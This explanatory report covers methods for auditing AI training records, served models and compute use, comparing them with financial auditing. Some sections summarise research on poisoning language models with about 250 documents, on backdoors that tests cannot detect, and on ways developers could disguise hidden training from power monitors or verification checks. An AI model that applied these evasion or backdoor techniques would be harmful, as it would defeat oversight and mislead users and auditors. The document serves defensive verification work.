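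Recomputation is also harder to evade than a simple statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a compressed model until its answers looked as likely, on average, as the original's. A test based on that average then performed near chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses recomputation, still detected the compressed model.

In another version, called Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compact summary of the model's internal values with each answer. In tests, it detected 4-bit compression after two tokens. But the provider could write an answer some other way and then run the correct model on it to obtain a valid summary. Having to run the correct model removes the savings from using a cheaper one, so the check should deter a reseller trying to cut costs. It would not deter a developer that wants to hide which model wrote the answer and is willing to pay to run both.

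Noise may become less of a problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes running models using whole-number arithmetic, so that an auditor can compare hashes of the outputs.

| | Hardware attestation | Statistical comparison | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | Signed reports and the expected hashes | Answers and, for API-TAIL, the model's weights | Answers, weights and usually the random seed |
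| Reported errors | No sampling error, since any change to a measured file alters its hash | API-TAIL: up to 6.9% false alarms. It detected between 0% and 100% of simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers | Token-DiFR: almost perfect for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens, with 1% false alarms |
| Main weakness | Says nothing about machines that do not report | Can miss a closely related model | Can miss small changes when the hardware differs |

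When a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute its answers. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several outside providers, asking for the most likely token each time so that no seed was needed. For a secret model, the best arrangement would be to attest the serving machines and give an auditor secure access to the weights to recompute a random sample of answers. Statistical tests are most useful for outsiders without such access.

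### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known service built around hardware attestation is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that a user's device will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple records that software in a transparency log. The device checks the server's proof automatically, so users do not have to remember to do it.

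Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for the company's own engineers, even during a serious failure. Researchers can run the server software on their own computers, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards for finding significant flaws. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* notes that the researchers' version differs slightly from the one on the servers in its start-up process and the core of its operating system.

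Apple designed the service to protect users' privacy. Its hardware attestation can also show which software answered a question, but not how Apple trained the model. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so users do not get the independent signature that Intel or NVIDIA would provide for another company's service.

Other companies can rent the necessary equipment. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support graphics processors with built-in protection, and that AI companies are exploring protected virtual machines, citing work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Brave. A chatbot's users can use this protection to check the model only if the company gives them reports they can verify.

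### The OpenMined trial

Secure hardware can also let an outside evaluator test a secret model with secret questions. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes it as a small-scale pilot on cloud infrastructure. The aim was to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

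According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial used GPT-2, which had been public for years, and part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges that the trial therefore missed its main goal, which was for two organizations to protect their own confidential material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites this work as evidence that routine outside scrutiny of important AI systems is "within reach", which is optimistic given how old and small the tested model was.

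OpenMined says it has since reached that goal with a proprietary model close to the leading ones. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for research on secure evaluations. To show that users receive the model that was tested, the evaluator would also need a hash of the tested model and a matching report from the machines that serve the model to users.

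## What an unbroken record leaves unproved

Suppose the fictional developer passes every check so far. Its signatures are valid, its roots match those in the log, the auditor's re-runs agree with the checkpoints, and the serving machines report that they are running the audited model. The developer could still have left something out of the record. It could also have accurately recorded documents that someone wrote to corrupt the model, or that it had no right to use.

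### No entry, no broken seal

Comparing hashes reveals an altered log entry, because the hash no longer matches, but it can't reveal an entry the developer never made. The checks can therefore miss an undeclared dataset, fine-tuning run or second model, much as Enron's books balanced even though they left out its partnerships' debts.

An undeclared model can matter even to people who use only the released one. Suppose the developer trains an undeclared model on the pirated novels, has it write a million stories, and records those stories as training data for the model it releases. Every entry about the released model would be true, and even a full proof of its training would pass, although the novels had influenced it through the undeclared model.

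In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit suggests that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but acknowledges that this would not prove they hadn't also trained other models. Financial auditors look outside the books for unrecorded bills, and an auditor of AI needs a similar trace that is hard to hide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find that datasets take up little physical space, while AI chips are specialized and fill large data centres. An auditor who can't find a hidden dataset may still find unexplained chip time.

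### Adding up the chip-hours

In compute accounting, the auditor works out how much computing the developer's chips could have done and subtracts the declared uses that the auditor has checked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal result, in which the verified jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity and leave no room for an undeclared run.

Suppose the fictional developer owns 200 chips and trains its model in a 30-day month. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour.

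| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (200 chips × 720 hours) | 144,000 |
| Declared: training the model | 60,000 |
| Declared: answering users | 62,000 |
| Declared: tests and small experiments | 12,000 |
| Declared: idle or under repair | 6,000 |
| Unexplained | 4,000 |

The unexplained remainder is less than 3% of the total, which looks reassuring. But the auditor cannot directly confirm the 60,000 chip-hours for training. Re-running segments shows how much arithmetic the training required, say 8.64 × 10^22 operations. How long the chips needed for it depends on how efficiently they worked:

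chip-hours = operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × share of the maximum achieved)

If each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour and achieved 40% of that, the training took 60,000 chip-hours. At 50%, it took 48,000. A developer that achieved 50% but claimed 40% would have 12,000 chip-hours to spare, in addition to the 4,000 in the table. The 12,000 alone would be enough to train a second model of the same size on a quarter of the data.

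Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may achieve from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training runs commonly reach about 50%. Among other things, they propose that the auditor assume the developer worked efficiently. In the example, the auditor would then credit only 48,000 chip-hours for training and find 16,000 unexplained, or 11% of the total. But an honest developer that achieved 40% would get the same result and have trouble showing that it had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency achievable in practice and perhaps helping the developer reach it.

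Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be more efficient than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be repeated calculations or an undeclared run half the size of the declared one. Baker and colleagues propose capping how much repetition a developer may claim, though a strict cap would make training less efficient.

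Even with much better estimates, compute accounting would miss small jobs. At the fictional developer's rate, one chip could train the finished model on another 10,000 documents in about half an hour. That could be enough to change how the model answers questions on some subject, and no auditor would notice an extra half hour in a total of 144,000 chip-hours. Compute accounting is therefore mainly useful for ruling out large undeclared training runs.

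### Asking the company that rents out the chips

A developer that rents its chips has a counterparty with its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's computing to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. For each customer, the provider would calculate

computing used = maximum operations per second × share of the maximum achieved × active seconds × number of chips

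and support the result with billing and usage records. The paper is about export controls, but an auditor of training data could use the same records. A provider's bill for 144,000 chip-hours is better evidence than the developer's own total, for the same reason that a bank's reply is better than a company's cash book.

The bill does not show what the chips were doing, and the formula still contains the uncertain share. An auditor who asks one provider learns nothing about the developer's account with another. Financial auditors have the same problem with undisclosed bank accounts. In both cases, part of the solution is to search the payment records for suppliers that the company has not mentioned. If a developer owns its chips, the auditor has no provider to ask, but the developer will have invoices for the chips and for electricity.

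### Snapshots on the chip

Shavit's 2023 proposal was one of the first detailed designs for monitoring large training runs. Software built into each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. The chip keeps a hash of the copy, or sends a signed hash to a server that the inspectors trust. Later, inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer must supply a training transcript that accounts for each hash. If the developer has trained an undeclared model, some chips will hold hashes that no declared transcript accounts for.

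This is a test of completeness, because it starts from the chips and works back to the record. Inspectors need a full list of the developer's chips to carry it out. Shavit proposes tracking every chip from the factory to its owner, which is feasible because few factories can make the chips.

He also calculates how many chips the inspectors would need to check. Take a company with 100,000 chips and a hidden run of about 10^25 operations. By his figures, the run would occupy 3.8% of the chips for a month. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and 62 inspections would give

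1 − (1 − 0.036)^62 ≈ 0.90

or a 90% chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would require around 24,000 inspections a year instead of fewer than 800. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He does not claim that the system would catch small ones.

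The design depends on chips whose owners cannot disable or falsify the snapshots. Shavit expected well-funded owners could defeat the protections and relied on physical inspection to find damage from tampering. Baker and colleagues also doubt the security features in current and upcoming AI chips, and note that fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Much of the later experimental work has therefore tried to monitor the chips from outside.

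### Measuring electricity

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. When a disguise was new to the classifier, it caught at least 99% of cases for three of them but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

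In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 doing only its declared work, which was answering prompts or sitting idle, and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate the fictional developer's 200 chips would produce more than 500 false alarms a day. The monitor can also miss hidden training, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the operator corrupts the original recording. The verifier can run some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but this exposes only some of these failures.

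One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the idea on simulated data. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried escaped detection in 13% of runs observed for a day. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality of model, so an operator using it would have roughly two to four times as many chip-hours to explain.

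These three methods can show that a chip is training a model, but not what data it is using. This makes them useful for detecting training on machines declared to be only answering users. But if the fictional developer adds the pirated novels to a declared training run, the meter will show training, just as it would without the novels.

Measuring how much computing was done is harder still, because the energy needed for one operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the number format of its declared work. With the most favourable restrictions, such as letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the observed conditions, the figure fell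 to 0.059.

Even 5.9% is a lot, because it is a share of the theoretical maximum, which real training falls well short of. For the fictional developer's 200 chips, it would be about 3 × 10^22 operations, more than a third of the declared training run. The calculation deliberately favours the cheat at every point, so someone may be able to hide less in practice.

None of these four studies tested a working data centre. They are good evidence that large hidden training runs leave physical traces, but an auditor could not yet use any of these methods to certify that a developer's record is complete.

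### Staff interviews and surprise visits

People who worked on an undeclared run know about it, even if the meters don't reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the paper describing GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out other people who might notice something, such as data-centre and supplier staff. Tips are also the most common way that frauds by employees and managers are discovered.

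Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and see how a company allocates its computing. To get useful answers, an auditor should ask about particular entries. An engineer might not know that the company has hidden a run, but could notice that an experiment they worked on is missing from the declared list for March. Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees make short, private visits of equal length to the auditor, so that the company cannot tell who reported something.

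Rewards may encourage people to report wrongdoing. Baker and colleagues cite the SEC, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with individual rewards of 10% to 30% of the fines their information helped bring about. They suggest paying only for independently confirmed reports, because rewards can also attract false accusations.

Interviews and tips work best against large projects. Two trusted engineers could run a half-hour fine-tuning job without telling anyone. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop models, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

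An auditor can also arrive unannounced. The PCAOB's fraud standard suggests observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations, so that managers cannot prepare. At the fictional developer, the auditor could choose some machines, check whether the jobs running on them appear in the record, and compare documents on the attached storage with the Merkle tree. A single surprise visit in a 30-day month has only a one in ten chance of coinciding with a three-day run, so the auditor should also examine what earlier jobs left behind, such as checkpoints and scheduling logs. The visit will not help if the hidden run took place in a building the auditor does not know about.

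### 250 documents

Complete records can still describe bad data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how little bad data may be needed to corrupt a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, intended to make a model produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for each combination to check that the results were not due to chance.

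The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but was unreliable with 100. Roughly the same number was enough for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest read more than 20 times as much text. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model should have needed far more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

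Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour that does little harm and is easy to measure. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. They also do not show that the number stays constant for the largest commercial models, or that the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But the fictional developer's model has 13 billion parameters, the same as the largest model tested, so the result for simple behaviours is directly relevant to it.

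### A sum too small to count

A financial auditor can usually disregard an error this small. The auditor of the furniture maker's $60 million in unpaid invoices accepted up to $1.2 million in false ones, or 2%. The same share of that $60 million as the share of poisoned text in the experiment would be $96. An auditor who allowed 2% of the fictional developer's documents to be false would accept about 21 million false documents, about 86,000 times the number of poisoned documents in the experiment.

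Random sampling helps even less here than with the 1,000 planted documents considered earlier. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of 250 planted documents, the auditor would have to sample about 13 million documents, and would then have to recognize the planted one. Giving longer documents a greater chance of selection, as auditors do with larger invoices, would not help either, because an attacker can write short ones.

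The definition of materiality still applies to training data, because even a small error is material if it would change someone's decision. However, the volume of altered data is not a useful rough guide to materiality. A false invoice for $100 makes the accounts wrong by $100, but nobody can calculate from reading a document how much it will change the model.

A more sensible approach is to sort the data by who could have written or altered it. An auditor might spend little time on a large archive of old newspapers with a known publisher and a hash recorded years ago. A few thousand pages from a website that anyone can edit deserve much more attention, as does a small batch added after filtering. Fine-tuning data should also get more scrutiny per document, and the hospital's collection may be small enough for someone to read all of it. Financial auditors looking for fraud similarly select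 journal entries for unusual features as well as size. This approach cannot give a statistical guarantee about documents the auditor did not examine.

### Planted behaviour that tests cannot find

An auditor who cannot find the bad documents could test the finished model for hidden behaviour, but detecting it can be impossible in practice, as Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and wants to check the result.

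The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers auditors who can only send inputs to a model and look at its outputs. A dishonest company adds a hidden check to the model, so that inputs carrying a valid digital signature produce whatever output the company wants and all others produce the normal output. To find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, the auditor would have to forge a signature. The result therefore holds for any model as long as digital signatures are secure, an assumption the tamper-evident record also depends on.

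An auditor who can inspect the model's weights and code might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower result for this case. For certain simple models, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly distinguish a tampered model from an unaltered one. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, and they do not cover the large language models behind chatbots.

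In the narrower result, the company manipulates only the random numbers that training starts from, and leaves the data and the training procedure alone. A record containing the correct data and code would look perfect, but proof of how the company chose the random numbers could prevent the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, or that the company prove it drew them fairly. The seed method of Choi and colleagues, which calculates the starting weights from the documents' hashes, should make this manipulation very difficult, but it would not stop someone planting behaviour through the documents themselves.

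Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended the attack to neural networks whose owner releases them in scrambled form, under a strong assumption about the scrambling. An auditor could reasonably refuse to approve a model in that form. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a planted behaviour without first detecting it. Its guarantees apply when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and nobody has shown that this holds for general language.

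These theorems mean that an auditor should not treat a clean set of tests as proof that a model contains no planted behaviour. Many real hidden behaviours may still be detectable, since most attackers will be less careful than the ones in the proofs.

### Licences and consent

A hash identifies a text but does not show whether the developer had the right to use it. A bought copy of a novel and a pirated one have the same hash if their text is identical. How the developer got the copy can matter in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train models on them, but that the law did not excuse the company for building a permanent library of pirated copies.

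Developers can record a licence beside each document, but the licence may be wrong. Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research project. They found that more than 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and more than half of those given were incorrect. A developer that copied these labels into a signed manifest would preserve the errors. Consent is harder to record because people can withdraw it, and because someone who uploads a photograph may not have asked the people in it.

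An auditor of training data would have to read licences, purchase records and consent forms, much as financial auditors read contracts to test rights and obligations. Hashes can show that these documents have not changed since the developer filed them.

### What the record is still good for

The record cannot show that the data is harmless or lawful, but it is still useful, especially after someone finds a problem. Suppose users discover that a certain phrase makes the fictional developer's model produce nonsense. The developer can search its recorded training batches and find the 250 documents that contain the phrase. The manifest shows which source they came from, and the signed statements show whether they were already there at collection or appeared after filtering. If they appeared later, the developer should investigate its own staff and systems. If a supplier signed the batch, the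 developer knows whom to question. If the source was an anonymous web page, the developer may only be able to trace it to the site that hosted it, but can still examine everything else from that site and check which of its other models used the same data.

With the record, the developer can also remove the suspect source, publish a new root and train again from the last checkpoint before the model was trained on any of it. How much training this saves depends on where the documents were. If they were scattered at random through the 100 segments, there is a 92% chance that at least one was in the first segment, so the developer would usually have to repeat the entire 60,000 chip-hours of training. If they were only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can restart from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Without a record, the developer would not know which checkpoint was safe or which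 documents to leave out.

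## Auditing a model and writing the opinion

The fictional developer registered the root of its training data in January, released the model in March and has used it to answer users ever since. Suppose the developer hires an independent auditor in July. Customers and the novelist's lawyers want to know whether they can rely on the record. The auditor has to combine hashes, re-runs, hardware reports and interviews into an opinion for people who will never see the developer's files.

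### Agreeing what to test

An audit of accounts starts with statements that management has signed. The closest equivalent for a model is its system card, in which the developer describes the model and the tests it ran. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives these cards some legal weight. It requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and allows it to do so in a system card.

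Cards are often vague about training data, so the auditor asks a senior executive to sign five claims that are precise enough to test.

| Claim | What the executive signs | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The eight released files have the hashes in the signed manifest | Download the files as an ordinary user would and hash them |
| Data | The 2^30 documents have the root registered in January | Hash every document and rebuild the root |
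| Training | Training on these documents produced the model | Re-run a random sample of segments |
| Service | This model answered users' questions throughout June | Compare hardware attestation reports with the manifest, and recompute some answers |
| Completeness | No other data or model contributed to the release | Look for documents, jobs and chip time missing from the record |

They also have to agree on criteria, such as whether "other data" includes documents that influenced the release only through a second, undeclared model. If it doesn't, the developer could truthfully call its record complete despite the pirated novels.

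They must also decide what counts as material. For the released files, a single changed weight is material, since checking every byte takes very little computation. For training, they settle on five false segments out of 100. Far less false data could change how a model behaves, so this threshold is a compromise to limit how much training must be re-run. The auditor should include the criteria in the report so that readers can see the compromise.

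### Testing the controls

Signing, hashing and logging serve as internal controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security standards, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to check that a developer signs its weights and checkpoints, tracks their versions and validates them before use. Auditors should also get a full list of the models that the developer made or changed during the period, and compare it with training-job logs and deployment systems. This comparison could reveal a model missing from the list, but all of these records come from the developer, so it would miss a training run that the developer left out of all of them.

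The auditor begins with two walkthroughs. The first follows one web page from collection to a training batch, and the second follows one model update from the first request to the live service. Next, the auditor changes one weight in a copy of the model and asks an engineer to load the copy on a test server, where the software should reject it.

To find out whether a control worked all year, the auditor takes a sample. Suppose staff changed the live service 400 times, and each change needed a second person's approval. If 5% of the changes had no approval, the chance of seeing none of them in a random sample of 59 would be about

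0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If all 59 sampled changes have a genuine approval, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the changes lacked one. The changes could still include 19 unapproved ones, so the auditor also looks for signs of management override, such as jobs that bypassed the scheduling software or changes that executives made with emergency access.

Like a financial auditor, a model auditor can rely on good controls and test less when the risk is a hacker or a junior employee. But good controls are a poor reason to re-run fewer training segments, because the re-runs check whether the developer's own leaders falsified the transcript.

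### Accounting evidence and AI evidence

The table sets evidence about a model beside the evidence that accountants use for the same assertion.

| Assertion | Accounting evidence | AI evidence | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Listed sofas found in the warehouse, and a reply from the bank | Files that match the signed manifest, and documents that match the registered root | A matching document exists, but the developer may not have trained on it |
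| Completeness | Later payments that reveal unrecorded bills | Documents on training machines that are missing from the tree, and unexplained chip-hours | Nobody sends a bill for a copied web page, and a small training job uses too little chip time to notice |
| Accuracy and valuation | Recalculated invoices | Re-run training segments, or a zero-knowledge proof | Re-runs match only within a tolerance, and full proofs of training cost too much for large models |
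| Cut-off | Shipping dates compared with dates in the books | Log entries and hardware reports that show when each version was in use | A log entry shows the latest date by which a file existed, not when the developer made or used it |
| Rights and obligations | Contracts and title documents | Licences, purchase records and consent forms | Licence labels are often missing or wrong, and authors may not know that anyone used their work |
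| Presentation and disclosure | Notes to the accounts, checked against accounting rules | The system card, checked against the records | No settled rules define what a card must disclose |

The evidence for existence is better in the AI audit than in the accounting audit. An auditor can count only some of the sofas and may miscount, but can check every training document. If the documents average 4,000 bytes, the collection is about 4.3 terabytes. One processor core can hash that in a little over an hour at the 1 gigabyte per second assumed earlier. As with bank confirmations, the auditor should run this check, not the developer.

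### Choosing segments and resolving mismatches

The training job crashed at the start of segment 71. When staff restarted it, the software read the documents in a new order that nobody recorded until segment 76, so the auditor cannot re-run segments 71 to 75. Since the training used each document once, these five segments should contain the documents that the other 95 segments did not use. The memorisation test can show whether the model learned from those documents, but not whether the developer added others.

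The auditor picks 42 of the other 95 segments at random. If five of the 95 were false, the chance of missing them all would be

53/95 × 52/94 × 51/93 × 50/92 × 49/91 ≈ 0.05

so the sample gives about 95% confidence, assuming that a re-run exposes any false segment it covers. It takes 42% of the original computing, or 25,200 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $76,000.

Segment 18 fails because its reproduction error is 6% and the limit is 5%. The auditor had used a different type of processor from the developer's, and a second run on the developer's type gives an error of 2%. The processor difference is a fair explanation because the two sides had agreed beforehand to allow one such retry. If the auditor could keep repeating a segment until it passed, the limit would mean little. If the retry had also failed, the auditor could not have replaced segment 18 with another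 segment, because a failure in a random sample is evidence about the segments outside the sample.

The hardware reports also show that from June 12 the serving machines loaded a chat template that differs from the released one. The approval for the change is genuine, but no one signed the new file or updated the system card. The auditor asks management to correct the claim, much as a financial auditor asks a company to correct its figures. The developer signs and registers the new template and restates which version it used on which dates.

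The third problem can't be fixed in the same way. The auditor lists every folder on the training machines' storage and samples documents from each. One folder holds 40,000 documents that are missing from the Merkle tree. Managers say the documents are left over from an abandoned experiment. Two engineers agree, but neither ran the experiment, and the scheduling logs for that week no longer exist. The auditor also finds 4,000 unexplained chip-hours, or 16,000 if the training was as efficient as it could have been.

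A developer may also refuse access outright. Under the financial standards on modified opinions, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies or disclaims the opinion, or resigns, and does not report that the hidden records are false. Brundage and colleagues cite these standards as a precedent but propose a harsher response, in which auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. The milder response is also right for AI, where a refusal may protect trade secrets or personal data, as long as the report states plainly what the developer withheld.

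### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

A financial auditor reports whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, which specify, for example, when the company may record a sale. No comparable rulebook defines what belongs in a model's training record, and recent laws do little to supply one. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those govern how an auditor works. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until common criteria exist, two developers could receive the same opinion on records that cover quite different things.

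A model auditor has few counterparties to ask for confirmation. A cloud provider, a publisher that licensed its archive and the keeper of a transparency log can each confirm part of the record, but none of them can confirm that the developer did not copy a particular website. Model audits also lack an equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping. Adding up chip-hours comes closest, but it cannot expose a small computing job.

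Models also change faster than auditors can review them. An opinion on a company's balance sheet at December 31 still applies to that date when someone reads it in March, and an opinion that a file has a certain hash doesn't go out of date either. But an opinion that this file is the one answering users can become wrong the next morning. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring the live service automatically.

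They also warn against portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Accountants avoid the equivalent problem by auditing a parent company together with its subsidiaries, although Enron showed that a company can move assets and debts outside the group being audited.

Much of the financial auditor's method still applies despite these differences. Managers make the claims and remain responsible for them. Auditors test each claim in the direction that could expose an error, prefer evidence from outsiders, examine random items as well as suspicious ones, and report what they could not check. None of this requires double-entry bookkeeping or accounting rules. The danger is that people will trust much weaker work because it is called an "audit". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest of their four levels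 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose the levels so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The table gives their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, and their January 2026 view of when each level would be ready.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Length and cost | Expected to be ready | What could still escape |
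|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Answers from several versions of the model, and some internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | Undisclosed training runs and deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, part of the training data, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
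| 3: High | All models and training data, with detailed logs backed by cryptographic provenance, such as proof of training | Several years, at several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4: Very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, hardware attestation, and facilities inspected at short notice | Continuous, at several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

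They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A typical level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its own approval procedure before a release. The auditor also checks statistically that the model in service is the one examined. At level 4, several audit teams work independently, and some of them take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

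The dates for the top two levels depended on significant investment starting soon. Research published in 2026 has tested some of the necessary parts. Liu and Sharma's signing program replayed training steps for a model with 2 billion parameters, and PAL\*M produced hardware attestation reports while fine-tuning one with 8 billion. Both were laboratory experiments on single models. A level 3 audit needs years of continuous monitoring of all the company's large training runs, so early 2027 now looks optimistic.

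The cost estimates are hard to reconcile with re-running as much of the training as the fictional audit does. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on the fictional developer's chips, and re-running 42% of that would cost about $87 million at $3 per chip-hour. Replaying 1% of the updates, as Liu and Sharma do, would cost about $2 million, which fits an annual budget of several million dollars. Proof of training at level 3 will therefore probably have to rely on records that the developer starts keeping before training begins.

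Placing tamper-evident logging at level 4 could lead developers to think they should wait to start. Brundage and colleagues have in mind formally verified software running across a whole company, which is a long way off. But developers can already sign a manifest and register a root in a public log, which would let even a level 1 auditor at least state exactly which files the evaluation covered.

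The fictional audit does not fit neatly into any level. It examines the training of one model more closely than level 2 requires, but it leaves out most of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover, including safety decisions, misuse and the company's other models.

### What the rules require

Illinois, California, the European Union and the White House have adopted rules or commitments on checking AI systems. None of these texts expressly requires developers to keep tamper-evident records of their training data or weights.

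Illinois's AI safety act largely follows the approach of California and New York but is unique in requiring an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance and assess its internal controls. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The fictional developer's model used less than a thousandth of that number of operations.

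The rule in the Illinois act that comes closest to covering tampering is about cybersecurity. It requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An auditor could test signatures and access controls under this rule, but the rule would not cover a swap of weights that the developer's leaders had authorized. The act has no rule about altered training data.

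The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor who leaves without copies may struggle to defend the opinion later. If the developer allows it, the auditor should record a hash of each file examined, so that a later reviewer can check that the developer is producing the same files.

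The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for a company of this size. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

California regulates the auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It also requires their reports to describe any material gaps in the evidence, which is useful for models because the gaps may matter more than the findings.

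The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the framework is voluntary and the law takes effect on January 1. An early version would have given developers a defence against injury claims if one of these organizations had certified the model. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for lenient auditors.

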